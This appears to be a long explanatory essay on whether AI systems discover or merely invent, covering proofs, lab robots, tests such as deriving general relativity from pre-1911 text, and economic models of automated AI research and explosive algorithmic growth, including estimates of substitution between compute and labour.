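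OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, produced both an invention and a discovery. The usual method takes about *n* log *n* operations for a signal of *n* numbers. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, reports that the minimum in the standard circuit model is about *n*√(log *n*). The method that achieves this minimum is an invention, and the fact that no method can do better is a discovery. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the new method may not be faster for signals of ordinary length.

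The Unique Games, Riemann and Fourier proofs all have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had also posed the Unique Games, Erdős and Riemann problems long before any AI system worked on them.

### Explaining a phenomenon

Machines have made discoveries in the laboratory too. Ross King's team built a robot, Adam, that studied what yeast genes do. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that Adam stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A later robot, Eve, looked for drugs and used each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. Automated discovery of this kind therefore came before the automated search for something that works. But Adam could consider only hypotheses of a form its designers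 had specified. King thinks researchers still have not worked out how a machine can invent its own concepts.

Language models can propose explanations of any form, but they are less careful about testing them. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. They also usually changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A model can find a good recipe without these precautions, but its conclusion that a particular change helped is more likely to be wrong.

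The weakness may be partly due to elicitation. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down in advance what numbers it expected and which results would make it stop. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 14 per cent loss to a 118 per cent gain.

They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. On their scale, repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030.

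A model that understood why methods work should do well on this test, so the test roughly measures understanding. The measure is rough because a model could also predict well from experience alone, much as ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with a false theory.

### Choosing a question

No measurement comparable to TasteVal exists for how well AI systems choose questions. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations models predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. But judging a list of ideas is different from noticing a question that nobody has asked, as Carnot did when he asked how efficient any engine could be. King thinks people are still better at telling important questions from those that are merely easy to work on.

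Jeannot, a computer scientist, worries more that AI will reduce the variety of research than that it will lack skill. Thousands of researchers now follow their own curiosity, and penicillin came from someone who was studying a different question. If most laboratories used a few similar models to choose their projects, they might all overlook the same things. This concern is reasonable, but it depends on how people use the models, since a laboratory could also ask them for unusual questions.

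### New combinations and new terms

Published papers give a broader but less direct view of AI in science. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared about 700,000 papers that used or developed AI methods with 430,000 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. They counted a paper as making a new combination if it was in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that scientists seldom cite together. They counted it as introducing a new term if it contained a phrase that had never appeared before and at least one later paper reused that phrase.

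| | Papers without AI | Papers with AI | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual combination of sources | 9.6% | 21.8% | +16.1 points |
| New term that others reused | 22.4% | 20.6% | +5.0 points |

In the raw figures, AI papers introduce slightly fewer new terms than other papers. But after adjusting for field, year, number of authors, number of phrases and similar factors, Ding and colleagues found that AI papers were more likely to introduce a new term. The adjusted comparison is fairer, partly because scientists have had less time to reuse terms from recent papers. AI is therefore associated with more of both kinds of novelty, but much more strongly with new combinations.

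Papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem were only 2.3 points more likely than papers without AI to introduce a new term, while papers that adapted a model to the problem were 10.2 points more likely. A biologist who runs a standard image classifier on pictures of cells may not need any new concepts, but one who redesigns the classifier may have to define a cell's "shape" in a form a computer can use.

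The study is weak evidence about whether AI systems can discover. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase in unusual combinations is automatic, because a biologist who uses AI will cite both biology and computer science. A new term may name a discovery, an invention or neither. The data also cannot show when a scientist got an idea from a chatbot, and most of the papers describe AI as a tool that people used in research they had planned themselves.

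### Tests of discovery

Rediscovering a known law can be a misleading test of whether a program can make discoveries. In the 1980s a program called BACON found laws by looking for ratios and products that stay constant in tables of numbers. One was the law that Johannes Kepler found in 1618, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the time it takes. Jupiter's orbit is 5.2 times as wide as the Earth's and takes 11.86 years. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141, and the same match holds for the other planets. But anyone who gives a program a table of distances and periods has already decided which quantities matter.

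Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he still recommends the test.

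Examiners could check part of the answer with numbers. In general relativity, a planet's oval orbit slowly turns, and with each revolution it turns through an angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds of arc per century, which matches a discrepancy that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century and could not explain.

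However, the date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the idea in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light. A system that had read everything up to 1911 would start with the question and part of the answer. Jeannot suggests a similar test with special relativity and a date of 1905, but Hendrik Lorentz had published its central equations in 1904. Jeannot doubts that language models could pass, because they recombine what they have read, while Einstein had to abandon accepted ideas about space and time. The Erdős result weakens this argument, because a new combination of known tools overturned what most experts believed.

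Nobody yet has a suitable model for testing whether an AI system could derive general relativity from earlier text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Meta's model of similar size was trained on nearly 280 times as much text. The 1913 model answered 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25 per cent, while a smaller modern model scored 77 per cent. Its training text was also in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on wrote in German. If a model like this failed to derive general relativity, we would learn very little about what AI systems in general can discover.

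A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge easily gets into old text. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and modern editors' notes. They also report that another team's model, which was supposed to contain no information from after 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936.

Some developers make the task easier by supplying the puzzle. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was first trained on text written before 1900, then taught through reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. Its developers knew which observations had turned out to matter, so the model did not have to pick them out from hundreds of minor anomalies. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes it harder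 for a model to recite an answer, but the model is still given the question.

A test on unsolved problems would avoid both difficulties. Examiners could ask a system to find something unexplained, propose rival explanations and invent an experiment that would give a different result under each. They would then run the experiment and repeat it with different equipment. AI research suits this test because a computer can run the experiments. A system could, for example, explain why a training method works and predict where it will fail before anyone tries it there.

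### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

Sorting tasks by how easily somebody can check the answer fits these results better than sorting them into invention and discovery. The results do not fit the idea that AI systems invent well and discover badly.

| | Quick and reliable check | Slow or uncertain check |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | A training recipe with a visible score, or a faster algorithm | A drug that has to be safe for decades |
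| **Discovery** | A theorem with a computer-checked proof | The reason a training method works, or a new theory of gravity |

AI systems have had their greatest successes, in both discovery and invention, on problems where answers can be checked quickly. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because a model can make many attempts in mathematics and programming and learn from whether they succeed, while feedback in fields such as biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

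Noisy experiments are most misleading when good ideas are rare. Suppose one proposed explanation in 1,000 is right, and an experiment supports every right explanation but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 proposals, about 51 will pass, and only one of those will be right. Generating more proposals does not improve that proportion. Requiring each proposal to pass three independent experiments raises it to about 89 per cent, but takes longer. A program like Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so a mathematician who has stated the theorem correctly can trust the first proof that passes.

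The evidence about slow checks is much weaker. TasteVal's hidden-score experiment suggests the same conclusion but was too small to be conclusive. Slow checks stop researchers from measuring how good a model is, as well as stopping the model from learning, so AI systems could be better at explaining things than anyone has been able to show.

The difference between discovery and invention matters even when results are easy to check, because a check on one can leave the other untested. Running a training recipe shows whether it works, but not whether the researcher is right about why. When Fable 5.1 mistakes a lucky run for an improvement, its final score may hardly drop, so the score will not correct the mistake. Wind tunnel tests did not correct Davis's equations either. If developers reward AI systems only for methods that score well, the systems may produce many good methods with wrong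 explanations, which will matter when somebody uses one of those explanations to design the next method.

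## How should models of automated AI research treat discovery and invention?

Economists who model automated AI research usually put all its results into one number, the quality of the algorithms. A better training method raises that number, and so does an explanation that leads to a better method. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a model of this kind to examine whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement without more computer chips. The model has no separate terms for discovery and invention, but one quantity in it depends largely on what researchers have discovered. Whitfill and Wu hold this quantity constant, and letting it grow can change the result.

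### Building the equation

Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, measured so that doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling the compute, and let *A*′ be the amount *A* increases each year.

Past progress raises *A*′ by giving researchers methods to build on, and lowers it by using up the easy ideas. The model represents the net effect by making *A*′ proportional to *A*^*φ*. If *φ* is 1, the same research effort produces the same percentage growth however good the algorithms already are. If *φ* is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in *A* makes the yearly addition only ten times larger with the same effort, so percentage growth falls to a tenth of what it was.

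Progress also depends on research effort, *F*. Doubling effort seldom doubles progress, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The model therefore uses *F*^*λ*, where *λ* is at most 1. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times the effort makes it about four times as fast.

Effort combines research compute, *K*, which researchers use for experiments, with labour, *L*. The full equation is

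*A*′ = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*,

where *θ* is a constant and

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *γ* is the weight on compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them more carefully. If *σ* is below 1, extra researchers eventually have to wait for computers. At *σ* = 0, the scarcer input alone determines the rate of progress, just as a haulage firm can't deliver more by hiring drivers if it has no lorries for them. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).

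Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can completely replace a human researcher. The number of copies a company can run is proportional to *A*, because better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. Labour therefore grows with *A*, and more labour raises *A* further.

### When growth becomes explosive

In this model, growth is explosive if the percentage growth rate keeps rising while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether that happens depends on *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to *A*, so *A*′ grows as *A*^*φ* × *A*^*λ*, and the growth rate rises if *φ* + *λ* > 1. When *σ* is 1, only the part of effort that comes from labour grows. When *σ* is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps effort, and only past progress can keep the growth rate rising.

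| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | With *φ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.4 | Long-run change in growth rate per doubling of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | 1.1, so explosive | Up 7% |
| *σ* = 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 | 0.86, so not explosive | Down 9% |
| *σ* below 1 | *φ* > 1 | 0.5, so not explosive | Down 29% |

"Explosive" growth need not be fast. In the top row, each doubling of *A* takes 93 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took eight months, the equation would have *A* reach infinity after about ten years. No real process reaches infinity, so the condition is best read as a test of whether progress speeds up or slows down.

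Failing the test also allows a large temporary speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with *ρ* = −0.2, or *σ* of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. With equal weights on compute and labour, the exact ceiling on effort is 2⁵, or 32. If parallel work also has diminishing returns, with *λ* = 0.6, the pace rises only eightfold. At *σ* = 0.5, the ceiling on effort is just 2. Someone planning for the next few years might therefore care more about the difference between 0.5 and 0.83 than about whether *σ* is slightly above or below 1.

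### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from what companies had bought. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 100 times as much compute per researcher when *σ* is 2, but only about three times as much when *σ* is 0.5. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations that allowed for errors in the data.

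This calculation treats a unit of research compute as equally useful whatever size of model a company is building. But a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute.

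The quantity *x* accounts for experiments that are smaller than full scale. With this change, the estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, more researchers would be useless without more experiments.

The same companies' records are thus either compatible with explosive growth or practically rule it out, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler version were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed its estimate. That favours the version with near-frontier experiments, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. For a given *x*, this amounts to assuming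 that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which they acknowledge could make the result badly wrong.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. That ratio is 27 times higher than the earlier one, though the two estimates may be based on different definitions of "training". An error of the same size every year would not change *σ*, but an error that grew or shrank would.

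The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate across the threshold. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings on *σ* inconclusive.

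### Returns to research effort, and four frictions

Chan and colleagues start from a simpler equation that leaves compute out, and combine *φ* and *λ* into a single number, the returns to research effort:

*r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*).

If research effort keeps doubling, each doubling eventually multiplies algorithm quality by 2^*r*. *r* is above 1 exactly when *φ* + *λ* is above 1, and it is 1.2 in the table's worked case.

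Their figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

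Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate how fast software would improve once AI systems do all the research. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The average *λ* in this calculation is 1.4, which is odd because it means parallel researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu rule out any value above 1. But keeping the same *r* and setting *λ* to 1 only lengthens the time to reach that speed to about two years.

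It depends much more on how Ho and Whitfill measured research. They counted published papers in each field, which misses ideas that came from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff. Between 2022 and 2025, compute grew by about 1.3 natural-log units per year, staff by about 0.85, and software efficiency by about 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, *r* comes to about 0.96, just below the threshold. They add that if *σ* is 1, a fixed supply of compute cuts every estimate to about a third of its value, so even the estimate of 1.9 would fall well below 1.

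Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could stop an explosion:

- **Diminishing returns.** Good ideas get harder to find and researchers get in each other's way. The estimates of *r* are meant to cover this, and suggest that it need not stop an explosion.
- **Compute and data.** The evidence on compute is mixed, for the reasons above. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, though models can also learn from their own attempts wherever a program can check them.
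- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled several linked fields of research and found that such tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist it.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result.

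They also give a reason to think the estimates of *r* are too high. The data come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some methods help only at large scale, so part of what looks like a return to research may have been a return to compute.

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. They use an index of AI capabilities on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and estimate that for progress to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI after a rise of about 16 points, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per point is rising.

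### Where discovery could enter

The quantity *x* in Whitfill and Wu's second version measures how far small experiments predict large ones. A company with as much research compute as training compute can run one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size accurately predict full-size results, the company can run a thousand of them instead, and *x* is 1,000.

Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed *x* does not affect the condition for explosive growth, because it multiplies the number of experiments by a constant factor. Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the company's largest model more efficient in the same proportion, so the experiment has to test something more ambitious.

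However, *x* can change, because it depends on what people know. A team that understands why a training method works can predict which results from a small run should hold in a large one, while a team that knows only that the method scored well has to test it again near full size. In Mokyr's terms, a wider epistemic base should raise *x*. Whitfill and Wu note that good extrapolation would make progress less dependent on compute, and Chan and colleagues list it among the ways around a compute bottleneck, but neither lets *x* grow in the equations.

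The next step is therefore an inference from Whitfill and Wu's equation, which they do not make themselves. Suppose that *x* grows along with algorithm quality, as *A*^*η*. The number of automated researchers grows as *A* and the number of useful experiments as *A*^*η*. If *σ* is near zero, the slower of the two determines research effort. For *η* between 0 and 1 that is the number of experiments, so *A*′ grows as *A*^*φ* × *A*^(*ηλ*), and growth is explosive if

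*φ* + *ηλ* > 1.

Raising *η* above 1 would not help further, because labour would then be the scarce input. With *φ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6, *η* has to exceed 0.83.

| *η* | Rise in *x* when *A* rises tenfold | *φ* + *ηλ* | Growth rate after *A* has risen a hundredfold (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | 6.8-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |

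More generally, the threshold for *η* is 1/*r*. The central estimates of *r*, from 1.2 to 1.9, give thresholds from 0.83 down to 0.53. If *r* is below 1, no growth in *x* is enough.

These requirements are hard to meet. In the worked case, researchers who can now learn from experiments 1/1,000 of full size would have to learn from experiments about 1/7,000 of full size by the time algorithms are ten times better, and keep improving at that rate. At some point an experiment is too small to show anything. With *η* = 0.9, *x* would rise from a thousand to a million while *A* rose about 2,150-fold, and by then growth would be only 36 per cent faster than at the start. In this case even a lot of discovery would do more to prevent a slowdown than to cause an explosion. Discovery could matter more if *r* is near the top of its range.

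Smaller experiments also finish sooner, an advantage the equation omits. A higher *x* would therefore ease the friction from slow processes as well as the shortage of compute.

Research taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn measure it, could enter the model the same way as *x*. A fixed advantage in taste would then speed up progress without changing the condition for an explosion.

Prediction cannot replace compute in every case. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme possibility in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. Researchers might then know which method would work best at a larger scale but be unable to use it.

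### Is x growing?

Nobody has measured *η*, but several papers from 2026 bear on how well small experiments predict large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the most encouraging. Earlier researchers had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie's team traced the problem to settings such as the learning rate, because small models are very sensitive to them and most researchers try only a few combinations. When the team tried 4 combinations at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, one was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters and trained in under an hour on one graphics chip.

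This is a discovery about small models, and it could raise *x* a good deal. Training compute grows roughly as the square of a model's size if the training text grows in proportion, so going from 100 million parameters to 4 million cuts the compute for each run about 625-fold. But a team that used to try 4 combinations and now tries 256 needs 64 times as many runs, so its total compute falls about tenfold.

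It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. The largest model tested had 268 million parameters, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies compound when researchers extrapolate a model's exact error. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a method's behaviour changes with size. As a demonstration, they correctly found that normalising before each layer's main calculation works better as models grow, which the field had taken years to establish. But they already knew the answer, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new method.

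A mistake in carrying settings from small runs to large ones can make a good invention look bad. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares a new version of an optimiser called Muon with the ordinary one. With a suitable rule for adjusting the learning rate, the new version's compute-equivalent gain grew with scale and reached 1.58 at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Without the rule, the new version was briefly competitive at middle sizes, but its gain then fell to 0.70. A company without the rule would have had good reason to abandon the new version.

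Results are worse for preference training, in which developers adjust a finished model using pairs of ranked answers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that settings transfer unreliably between model sizes and families. A short run on the target model could be a better guide than results from a neighbouring size. In one set of experiments, rankings of settings became informative after about 30 per cent of the training. An experiment of that length corresponds to an *x* of only about 3.

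So *x* probably differs greatly between kinds of research, and a single value would hide this. We also can't tell from these papers whether *x* rises as algorithms improve. New methods bring new settings and new ways to fail, so researchers may have to keep making discoveries just to stop *x* from falling. Automation could even lower *x*, because AI systems that search for whatever scores best in small runs may find methods that work only in small runs.

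### Whether one aggregate equation is enough

A forecaster could reasonably object that this detail is unnecessary. If *x* has always grown as *A*^*η*, past data already include its effect. Anyone who fits the aggregate equation will estimate *φ* + *ηλ* as one exponent and get the same forecast as from a model with a separate term for discovery. Cunningham and colleagues take a similar view of how human researchers, AI systems and compute combine. They doubt anyone knows the right formula, but think forecasters need to know only how algorithmic progress responds overall to better AI, which somebody might measure without understanding the parts.

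The objection is strong for short forecasts. An extra parameter that nobody has measured can easily make a forecast worse, and 27 observations were too few to determine even *σ*. The aggregate equation is the better choice for predicting next year's progress from a steady trend.

Extrapolating the aggregate exponent is less safe when automation changes the mix of research. Suppose that *η* has been 0.5, so the aggregate exponent is 0.8. A forecaster who extrapolates from this will expect the growth rate to fall to 0.4 times its present level by the time *A* has risen a hundredfold. If AI systems are very good at finding out why methods work, and *η* rises to 0.9, the growth rate will instead be 1.2 times its present level. If they mostly produce methods that score well in small tests, and *η* falls to 0.2, it will be 0.17 times its present level. The forecast would be too low by a factor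 of three in the first case and too high by a factor of more than two in the second, and the forecaster could not have predicted either error from past data.

Other models show that splitting the aggregate can change the answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from the amount of research they get out of each unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur, and the slower one determines the outcome. One of the two conditions, *λη* > 1 − *φ*, has the same form as the condition for *x*, although Tadepalli's *η* measures how quickly automated researchers become cheaper to run. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, whereas knowing all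 the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. A model with one measure of progress could not have shown which of the two rates to study.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a model with two kinds of algorithm, of which AI speeds up only one. If the compute costs of the two add together, then

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose both start at 1, so that *A* is 0.5. If AI makes *A*₂ ten times better, *A* rises to 0.91. With a thousandfold improvement, *A* is still just below 1. Growth therefore speeds up only until the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

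Neither model divides research into discovery and invention, which partly supports the critic's view. Dividing research by how easily results can be checked fits AI systems' record so far better and may predict more. There is a narrower case for treating discovery separately, because knowing what will work at full scale reduces the number of experiments needed, and a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot get more experiments simply by running more automated researchers.

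### What data would decide

The most direct evidence would come from companies' own records. A company that tests a method on small models and later uses it in a large one can compare the two results. For each year, it could find the smallest experiments that ranked methods in the same order as full-size runs, say nine times out of ten. Their size relative to the largest model gives *x*, and the change in *x* as algorithms improve gives *η*. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) offers three measures that could help: how predictable a model's final error is, how much a small mistake in the learning rate worsens the result as models grow, and how far a scheme that transfers well falls short of the best result at scale. The third is useful because a scheme can make small runs more predictive while making the large model worse.

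Such records are biased because companies normally scale up only the methods that did well in small tests, so they rarely learn which rejected methods would have succeeded. To measure *x* properly, a company would have to scale up a few rejected methods chosen at random. This would be expensive, and Ho and Whitfill note that only a few organisations have enough compute to run any test at full scale.

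To estimate *σ*, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on the two inputs, twice the labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if *σ* is 0.5, by 41 per cent if it is 1, and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these increases apart. Ten times the labour, which is a realistic increase with AI, would raise effort 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.6-fold for the same values of *σ*. Those differences would be much easier to notice.

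Outsiders also need to know how companies divide their research budgets. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much goes to people, experiments and running AI systems. The last category is changing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, to help distinguish better methods from methods that merely need more compute.

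Comparing *η* in records from before and after AI systems began designing most experiments would test the objection to splitting the aggregate. If *η* is about the same in both periods, forecasters can drop *x* and keep the single equation. If it has changed, a forecast based on the old exponent will be wrong even if the estimates of *φ*, *λ* and *σ* are correct.
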